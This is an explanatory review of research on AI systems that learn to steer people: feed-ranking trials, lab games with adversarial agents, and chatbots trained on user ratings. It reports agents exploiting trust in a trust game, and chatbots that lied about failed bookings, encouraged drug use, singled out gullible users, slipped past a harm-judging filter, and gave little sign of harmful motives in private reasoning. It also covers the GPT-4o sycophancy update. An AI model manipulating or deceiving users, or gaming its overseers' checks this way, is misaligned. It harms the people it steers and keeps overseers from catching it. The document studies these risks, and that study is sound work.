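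In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray and colleagues found that their five rankings reduced polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and if none of them had really changed, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 40 per cent, assuming the outcomes were independent. The finding is more believable because all five rankings shifted polarisation in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. However, the team found no effects in the surveys inside the feed.

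The new rankings also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, mainly for those who got the ranking that added news or the one that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation about as much as any in the trial, but people who got it did no better on questions about the news.

Much shorter exposures can also affect people's beliefs, at least when researchers measure them straight away. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,000 people stated their beliefs on six topics, saw feeds of three posts, and then stated their beliefs again. The university reports that alternative rankings can help people form more accurate and less polarised beliefs. Because the second survey came only minutes later, the result doesn't show whether the new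 beliefs last.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

The trial on X asked a question that the Facebook trial could not, because some X users had been using the chronological feed to begin with. About a quarter of the participants had, and Gauthier and colleagues could see what happened when half of these people switched to the algorithm. For everyone else, they could see what happened when half switched it off. They found very different effects, given here in standard deviations:

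| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects in every case except the last, while switching it off had no significant effects. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, with an interval from 1.8 to 13.0.

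Switching the algorithm off did not undo this shift. A small sample can't explain this, since the people who started on the algorithm outnumbered the others by about three to one. A full reversal would have appeared in the table as −0.12 for all attitudes together, but the published figures imply an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a full reversal is unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, against 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. These choices also changed their chronological feeds, where the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. People who switch the algorithm off still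 follow those accounts and continue to read their posts.

This would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes. People who had used Facebook's ranked feed before the trial would already have followed many accounts it had shown them. Trials in which people leave a platform altogether fit the same explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers set in advance. People who leave a platform also gain free time, so these trials can't isolate the effect of the accounts.

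But nobody in the trial on X switched the algorithm on and then off again. The idea that its effect lasts comes from comparing two groups that already differed. X made the algorithmic feed the default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still play a part. A better test would switch the algorithm on for people who had avoided it, switch it off for half of them after seven weeks, and survey everyone again some months later.

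### How much such effects matter

Sceptics have a good case, and the trials give it plenty of support. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a misperception that social media is a primary cause of broad problems such as polarisation, or that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.027 standard deviations means that a random person with one of the new rankings is less polarised than a random person without one about 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Even the much larger shift on X gives only about 53.5 per cent, and seven weeks of the algorithm did not detectably change people's party affiliation.

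The conditions of the trials probably made effects easier to find, too. Piccardi and colleagues chose people whose feeds contained at least 5 per cent political or social content and studied them during a presidential campaign. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against generalising too far from such a heated period. Changing feeds has also shifted people's feelings about the other party less than some brief interventions have. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly a single message or exercise, moved ratings on the same thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees.

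A trial of 23 minutes on an imitation of YouTube is plainly too short, but that objection is weaker for a trial of six months. Stray and colleagues think their results had probably levelled off by then, because users take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. If that's right, running the same trial for two years might not reveal much more. It would still miss how people form their habits when they first join a platform. Most of the volunteers had already been using ranked feeds, which is why the people on X who hadn't been are so informative.

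The trials also change only the participants' feeds. A politician who gains attention by insulting opponents has no reason to stop because a few thousand people no longer see the insults, but might try something else if a platform changed the feed for everybody. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the full effect larger than the one they measured. They also expect less polarised people to share posts that are less polarising with their friends. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial's design could not test them.

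An average can hide large effects on a few people. A mean shift of two degrees could come from everyone moving by two degrees, or from one person in twenty moving by forty while the rest don't move, which would be more alarming. In the trial on X, Republicans and independents seemed to account for most of the change while Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Piccardi and colleagues found no such differences between the groups they had decided in advance to compare. But the people most at risk might not belong to any group a researcher thinks to compare, and a recommender with data on each person's clicks could still treat them differently from everyone else.

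Small average effects can matter on a large platform. A shift in opinion of five percentage points among millions of people could decide a close vote if it changed how they voted, but no trial has shown that a feed's ranking changes how people vote.

### Whether the feeds learned to change people

These trials measure how a feed affects people, but they can't show why the algorithm promotes what it does. X's algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because their posts got immediate clicks, because the company's owner wanted it to, or because people who follow such accounts come back more often and training rewarded the algorithm for that. Only the last would be learned steering, but all three would have produced the same survey answers. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they cite an earlier study in which Twitter's algorithm favoured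 right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

The trials give some evidence on whether changing people would be profitable. Polarising them doesn't obviously increase engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder political ones, and that adding or removing them did not change time on X by a statistically significant amount. The trial may have had too few participants to detect a difference. People who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07 per cent of what they saw, against 0.52 per cent in the control group, and even this doubling was not significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, however, people with less polarising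 feeds spent more time on X.

Changing whom people follow looks like a better candidate. The change outlasts the post that caused it, which helps to meet the persistence condition, and each new account gives the platform more posts that the person has asked to see. But nobody seems to have measured whether following these accounts because of the algorithm led people to use X more.

Effects that spread through a whole network are harder for a system to learn from, even if they are large. Suppose a platform tests two recommenders on random halves of its users, and one of them makes public argument angrier and more absorbing for everybody. Both halves then spend more time on the site, so the comparison does not credit the increase to the recommender that caused it. The researchers' trials miss such effects for the same reason. A feed could therefore change a society a great deal even if training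 never selected it for doing so.

A platform could test for learned steering more directly. It would train two recommenders on the same records, one that credits each post with the following month's visits and one that counts only the immediate response. After randomly assigned groups had used them for some months, it would move everyone to the same third feed. If the first group then followed different accounts and used the site more than the second group, a better-matched feed couldn't explain the difference, because everyone would have the same one. The first recommender would probably have changed people in a way that increased their visits. Outsiders with a browser extension can rearrange a feed but can't retrain the system behind it. That may change on Bluesky, where several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that would let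 people create their own recommenders.

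## Agents that learned to steer people in laboratory games

Researchers who can't retrain a platform's recommender can still build their own learning system, reward it for changing what people choose, and test it on volunteers. They have mostly done this with simple games that record every choice and take minutes to play.

### Practising on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) set out a general method for training an agent to steer people's choices and tested it on three tasks. Dezfouli and Nock worked at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The team calls the agent an adversary even when its aim is benign.

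Reinforcement learning needs far more attempts than people have patience for. In the two-choice task below, the adversary trained for up to 900,000 steps, so Dezfouli and colleagues had it practise on a simulated player. To build this player, they first fitted a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the game, to records of people playing the ordinary version. After each round, the network takes in the player's last choice and the resulting reward, updates its summary, and gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

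In the second step, they froze this network and trained the adversary against it. The adversary controls what the simulated player sees or wins, and it receives its own reward when the player does what the researchers want. It is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole game.

A real person then takes over making the choices. In two of the tasks, the network keeps running in the background. It takes in the person's choices and passes its updated summary to the adversary, which can then respond to that particular player.

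Other researchers have since used a similar design. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) describes a system that trains one agent to simulate users, then uses the simulated data to train a second agent that regulates the behaviour of real users. According to the paper, earlier projects either needed thousands of participants or settled for a much simpler algorithm.

### Two squares, a space bar and a loan

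Dezfouli and colleagues recruited their test players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They had trained each adversary on a model of other people.

| Task | People whose records trained the model | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target | 50% if people chose evenly |
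| Go/no-go | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments |
| Trust game, fair outcome | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

In the first task, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they had won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward, trying to make the player prefer a target square that the researchers had picked in advance. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not reward only the target. The task and this limit come from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019).

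Simulated games show how the adversary got around the limit. It rewarded the target several times in a row until the player had settled on it. It then placed rewards on the other square while the player was unlikely to choose it, which used them up without the player noticing. After that, it rewarded the target only some of the time, which was enough to keep the player choosing it, and temporarily increased the rewards if the player strayed. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. With them, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

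The adversary gave people no arguments and no information beyond the smiley faces, so the task is closer to animal training than to persuasion. Unlike in the invented cases of suppliers and legislators, the software handed out the rewards itself and didn't have to get other people to do it.

The adversary's success depended on training against the right kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, the simple algorithm from the recommender simulations. That adversary got the algorithm to choose the target about 73 per cent of the time, but managed only 58 per cent against the model of human players. The adversary trained on the human model reached 76 per cent against that same model. An agent with a poor model of people would probably lose most of its influence over them.

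The adversary had less control and less information in the go/no-go task. Players pressed the space bar when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which came up in 10 per cent of 350 trials. The adversary could change only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about the individual player. It placed more of them late in the session, when people made more mistakes, but still spread them out enough to keep people from expecting them. This caused about two extra errors per person. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 errors or more, which may have hidden some of the effect by removing the people who did worst under the adversary.

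In the trust game, the person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose what share of the result to pay back. One version of the adversary, which was rewarded for its own earnings, began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at first, it repaid as much as 75 per cent to encourage them to invest more.

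This version comes closer to learned steering than the other tasks, in which the researchers specified the behaviour they wanted and the agent learned how to produce it. Here they rewarded only earnings, and the agent learned in training that it could earn more by first gaining investors' trust. The researchers could easily have predicted this strategy, though, since con artists have long used it.

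Dezfouli and colleagues trained the other version to make the outcome fair. Its reward was zero until the last round, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. Like the version that took people's money, it learned to influence how much they invested, and it made generous early repayments to people who invested little. It needed larger investments because it can't equalize earnings when the investment is too small. Someone who invests 4 of their 20 units keeps 16, while the adversary receives only 12 even if it repays nothing. If they invest 10, the adversary receives 30 and can return a third, which leaves both players with 20.

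### A hand-written rule that did as well

A rule written without machine learning can influence people in the two-choice task. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe a rule they wrote for Dan and Loewenstein's competition. They guessed that people like regular patterns, so their rule rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, and so on up to every fifth before shortening the gaps again. The pattern stopped when the player tried the other option.

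The rule beat every other entry, and its 262 players chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues had got with a learned adversary. The two results come from different groups of people, so a small difference between the methods could have gone unnoticed. But on this task a good hunch about psychology seems to have worked about as well as a trained network. The learning procedure has the advantage that Dezfouli and colleagues could use it on three quite different tasks without a new hunch for each.

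Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also measured how much the influence reduced people's winnings. Their players were trying to win as much as possible, yet on average they won no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards and the rest won 24.6, a loss of about three cents at a cent per reward.

### Influence learned from recordings of a cooking game

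Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without a simulated person. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings, so the agent can't test its guesses by acting on them during training. The algorithm they used therefore lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support.

The recordings showed pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, so the agent could score more by getting its partner to deliver the soup.

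The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and go off to fetch ingredients. In one game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the person dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had used this strategy on purpose. But some players had put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a nearby plate and served soup with it. Training gives a high value to having a plate near the partner, because soup often follows, and then passes some of that value back to the act of putting a plate there, so the agent can combine the two behaviours into a strategy.

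A second experiment aimed at a longer-lasting change. Soups made only of tomatoes counted double, and the kitchens were laid out so that players could get in each other's way. Hong and colleagues added a network that estimated the partner's current strategy from their recent moves. The agent learned to stand between the partner and the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. These recordings may have contained more deliberate influence, because one player in each pair knew about the bonus and the other knew only that they lacked some information.

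Ten people tested the agents, over 30 games for each kitchen and method. The agents trained offline scored higher with human partners than agents that imitated the recorded players, and in the second experiment the version that estimated the partner's strategy did best. To check whether the higher scores just reflected better cooking, Hong and colleagues paired the second experiment's agents with a scripted partner that always went for the onions, whatever its partner did. All the agents then scored about the same, so the best agent's advantage with people probably came from people changing what they did. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a similar comparison to define tampering.

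Hong and colleagues also found much higher scores in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because no soup is ready when a game begins and people get used to a kitchen as they play. The blocking agent does seem to have changed more than a single move by its partner, because it could stop blocking once the partner had switched to tomatoes. But a game lasted only 400 steps, and ten people are too few to show how much this influence varies between people.

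It would also help to know how the partners felt about being steered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a survey from a more recent *Overcooked* experiment, which tested coordination and not influence. After each game, 73 people rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." An agent that blocks the onions might raise the score and still be rated poorly on that statement.

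### Managing a shared pool

The largest of the newer experiments put an agent in charge of a small economy. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four players draw on a common pool of 200 units. Each round, the agent decides how much to give each player. Players keep what they like and return the rest to the pool, where it grows by 40 per cent. If everyone keeps too much, the pool runs out. The agent's reward was the total the four players kept over the whole game.

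Koster and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, followed Dezfouli and colleagues in training networks to imitate recorded players and then training the agent on those networks. In the first experiment with new people, 40 groups played under the agent and kept about 150 per cent more than groups under the best of three fixed rules. When a player returned nothing, the agent usually withheld payments for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer. Its offers tended to predict players' later returns rather than follow their earlier ones, which fits the idea that it was coaxing them.

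The researchers then studied the agent's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that roughly copied it. The rule paid players in proportion to what they had returned until the pool was nearly full, and then paid them more equally. In the next experiment, it did about as well as the agent. A retrained agent later produced a somewhat larger total, but the simple rule shared the money more equally, and players clearly preferred it and found it fairer and easier to understand. They had also read an explanation of how the rule worked, but had been told only the agent's goal, which may partly explain their preference.

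In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. The total that players kept grew from the first game to the third under the agent, but shrank under a rule that always paid in proportion to returns. Familiarity seems to have strengthened the agent's influence. This effect may depend on players sharing the agent's goal, since they earned more when it succeeded. Someone who had just lost money to the selfish agent in the trust game would have good reason to invest less next time.

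### From a short game to ordinary life

Delayed rewards did not stop the agents in these games from learning. The fair agent in the trust game learned to be generous in the early rounds even though it received no reward until the tenth. Records of a few hundred players were also enough to train an agent that worked on new players, which partly answers the doubt about whether a system could have a good enough model of people to practise on during training.

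But records from a few hundred people would cover very little of what a supplier might do over a year, even though they can cover most of what happens in a game with two buttons. A model fitted to ordinary behaviour also becomes less reliable as an agent pushes people into situations that the records don't contain. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest collecting people's responses to the agent, retraining the model on them and repeating the process. Koster and colleagues did a round of this with data from 453 more groups.

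Researchers have mostly not tested whether the effects last. The agents received no reward after a session ended, so their training could not favour lasting changes in players' behaviour. A player who leaned towards the left-hand square for 100 choices may have had no such preference an hour later.

The stakes were also small. In the trust game, someone who never invested could keep all 200 units, worth two dollars. People might look harder for signs of manipulation if their rent depended on the outcome. But they might also be easier to influence when they are frightened or in a hurry, and a game played for so little money can't show which effect is stronger.

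The agents had unusual control over what happened to the player, including every smiley face in the two-choice task, whereas a shop's customers can compare prices elsewhere or ask a friend. Software can gain some of this control by limiting what people can do. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that did this openly and for the players' benefit. It gave people a shortened list of actions in a game about fighting wildfires, and a learning algorithm adjusted how much choice they had. In a study with 1,600 participants, people with the shortened lists did about 30 per cent better than people playing alone.

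The games restricted the agents as well. The adversary in the two-choice task could only grant or withhold a reward, and the cook could only move around a kitchen and handle objects. Neither could flatter people, argue with them or lie to them, as a language model can.

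## Language models trained on approval, sales and votes

Training can reward a language model for flattering people or lying to them. Companies usually finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning on ratings of its replies. Paid annotators supply most of these ratings, but companies are increasingly interested in ratings from users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, because they are free. A user's rating is also easier to influence because the chatbot has everything the user has written so far, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations, while it normally has no information about the annotator.

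### A chatbot rewarded with thumbs up

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. They chose four settings where they expected such training to go wrong.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
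| Booking | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after a harmful choice | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot was Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. The same model played the users and gave the ratings, except in the advice setting, where Williams and colleagues found its ratings unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations for the conversations. Williams and colleagues used 128,000 of these across 28 variants of the four settings.

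The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), can learn from single ratings, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, and the researchers selected the conversations with the best and worst ratings. Training then made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely, and the updated chatbot started the next round. The chatbot could find new behaviour only through random variation in its replies. Outside the advice setting, it was almost entirely harmless at first, so Williams and colleagues were surprised when harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The behaviour grew more extreme with further training.

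In one conversation after training, a chef who has given up heroin is nervous about a food critic's visit and wonders about taking a small dose. The chatbot calls this a great idea. In another, a couple wants a restaurant table for their anniversary, but the booking system is down and returns an error message with a warning against giving false information. The chatbot congratulates the couple as if the booking had gone through.

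Only some of this is steering. The chef wanted heroin before the conversation began, so the chatbot can get a good rating by endorsing that wish, without changing anything about the chef. But the couple give a good rating only if they come to believe in a booking that doesn't exist.

The advice setting comes closest to the full claim. The user is undecided about a harmful action, and the chatbot gets more reward later if the user takes it. In one example, a transplant patient follows the chatbot's advice to skip a dose of anti-rejection medicine, then comes back delighted. But Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, because the simulated users have a good experience whenever they choose the harmful action.

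Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so training only had to link a reply to effects at most one step later. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and the chatbot did not become much more harmful than it had with one or two. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That may be right, but the experiment shows little about influence that takes weeks to work.

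### Two users in a hundred

Many people who ask for help with a drug habit would rate an honest reply higher than one that encouraged the habit. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users in the therapy setting into those who were "gameable", meaning that harmful tactics could win good feedback from them, and those who were not. The notes that stood in for the chatbot's memory gave gameable users traits suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent.

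The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users even when they made up only 2 per cent of the total, and it behaved well with nearly everybody else. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a chef called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and snaps at his wife. When notes describe him as independent, the chatbot praises him for admitting the harm and offers to look for the causes, but it blames his staff and family and tells him to assert his dominance when the notes describe him as gullible.

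An invented example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose everyone gives an honest reply a thumbs up half the time, while encouragement gets one 90 per cent of the time from the 2 per cent of users who are gameable and 10 per cent of the time from the rest. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 50 per cent, one that encourages everyone averages 11.6 per cent, and one that encourages only the gameable users averages 50.8 per cent. As long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it loses no approval from the other 98 per cent by encouraging the gameable users. Because the gain is under one percentage point, a company watching its average rating would probably miss it.

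In real use, a chatbot isn't told which users are gullible. In further runs, the chatbot also learned to tell the groups apart by arbitrary traits or by subtle differences in the opening message. Even when the groups began identically, it could use the first exchange to find out which group a user belonged to, much as the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation first found out a user's politics. It made somewhat more mistakes in some of these runs. Half of the users were gameable in all of them, so it remains open whether the chatbot would learn to pick out gameable users from faint cues if they made up only 2 per cent of the total.

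Williams and colleagues also let one trained chatbot reason privately in writing before it replied, which it had not done in training. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often it openly accepted deceiving users for their benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence about anything like intent. But it suggests that a monitor that searches the reasoning for malice would find very little.

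Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. All of these models are much smaller than the ones companies now sell.

### Remedies that hid the problem

Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests. In the therapy setting, the chatbot's score on a toxicity test fell from 0.12 to 0.04 after training with safety data mixed in, but it still encouraged users to harm themselves and others.

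The standard tests were poor at finding the problem. They measured toxic language and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Scores often barely changed after training on user ratings, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. The behaviour is triggered by stored notes suggesting that a user is easily led, and the questions in a general test don't come with such notes. A developer can examine conversations like those used in training, but an outside tester usually can't.

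Williams and colleagues had more success when they asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and removed the ones it rated harmful before training. They tried guiding its judgments with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

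In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking. When its tool failed for a user who wanted a weekend pass to a film festival, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer. The user never hears about the error, so doesn't give a bad rating for it, and only mild advice reaches the judge. This is closer to steering than the original lie, because the chatbot now tries to change what the person wants.

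The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. The judge recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from the borderline cases that passed and then produced replies the judge would have rejected.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy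 in GPT‑4o*.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included other changes, such as fresher data and a different use of memory, which had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not report a comparison with a model trained with every change except the ratings. User feedback is therefore a plausible cause, but this account doesn't show how much it contributed.

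OpenAI's checks before release failed. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the results of its other automated tests looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Users' approval was therefore used twice, as a reward during training and when the company chose between versions. Krueger and colleagues had found that choosing between learners in this way can favour behaviour that the training step alone would not.

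Ratings from real users can help push a widely used model towards telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI reported no measurements of its users' beliefs or habits, so it is unclear whether the update changed them. Users give a flattering reply a thumbs up straight away, so the rating doesn't reflect how the reply affects them later.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would in future block a launch over problems such as deception, even if users liked the model. It had also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. The change should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it also gives later reward more weight, which in the worked example of a recommender made narrowing a user's tastes the higher-scoring strategy. A chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over many months could score well by making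 people dependent on it, if dependent people say they are satisfied.

Some worse cases may have a similar origin. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known incidents of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. One of the companies, Chai Research, had published an account of how it rewarded its chatbots for engagement. The replies in published screenshots resemble those in the experiment, but that can't establish the cause, especially as companion apps may attract more vulnerable users.

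### Pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou rewarded models for winning a competition. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign speeches for candidates for Congress, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

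GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas, each with its own biography. The model in training wrote two pitches for the same product. For each persona, GPT-4o-mini wrote some thoughts about both pitches and then chose one. El and Zou used 1,024 products, 1,024 candidates and 1,024 articles for training, and another 1,024 of each for testing.

They compared two ways of learning from the audience. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand, and the losing pitch goes in the bin. If a is the product description and m the winning text with its reasoning, training minimises the average of

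−log π(m | a)

where π is the probability that the model gives to that text. Making the winning text more probable lowers this number.

A vote shows which pitch won but not why. Text feedback, which El and Zou introduce, therefore adds a second exercise, in which the model also learns to predict the thoughts t₁ to t₂₀ of all the personas about the two pitches, m₁ and m₂. Training now minimises

−log π(m | a) − [log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

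Ideally, a model that can predict a customer's objections will write pitches that avoid them. On average, models trained with text feedback won slightly more contests than those trained with rejection fine-tuning.

Rejection fine-tuning is a simple relative of full reinforcement learning. Its first step goes in the same direction as REINFORCE would if a winning pitch received a reward of 1 and a losing pitch 0. Later steps differ because El and Zou trained their models in a single pass over a fixed set of winning texts, and the audience never judged what the trained models wrote. A tactic that the untrained model rarely uses would have little chance of spreading. Repeated rounds of feedback and training, like those Williams and colleagues ran, can build on each small change, so a company that used them might see larger gains and larger harms.

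### Gains and harms from the same model

El and Zou measured success by comparing each trained model with its untrained version in contests judged by the simulated audience. In the table, a gain of 5 means the trained model won 55 per cent of these contests. To measure harms, they had GPT-4o judge each text three times and had people check the accuracy of its judgements. The arrows show the percentage of texts with a problem before and after training.

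| Model and method | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Election gain | Disinformation | Social media gain | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | 2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | 5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | 4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 |
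| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Populist rhetoric was common from the start and rose from 27 to about 30 per cent of Qwen's speeches. Unsafe encouragement also rose, but stayed below 2 per cent. Across the two models and five kinds of harm, harm increased in nine of ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell under both methods even as the posts received more likes.

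The abstract gives a misleading picture of the trade-off because it combines results from different models and methods. It sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 per cent, while the 14.0 per cent rise came from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9 per cent gain in votes came from Llama, but the increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in votes with the method that produced those increases. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. El and Zou kept these figures in the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

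The percentage increases also make some small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 per cent, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be due to chance. If each text counts as an independent sample, the only increase in the table that clearly exceeds chance is in Qwen's social media disinformation, which rose from about 17 posts to 41 with one method and 49 with the other. The main evidence for a general pattern is the number of measures that moved in the same direction.

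That pattern was weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of personas built from demographic profiles instead of biographies. The models' average gains in sales and elections were larger, but harm increased in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, method and measure, compared with 18 for the original audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time, while disinformation on social media and unsafe encouragement mostly fell.

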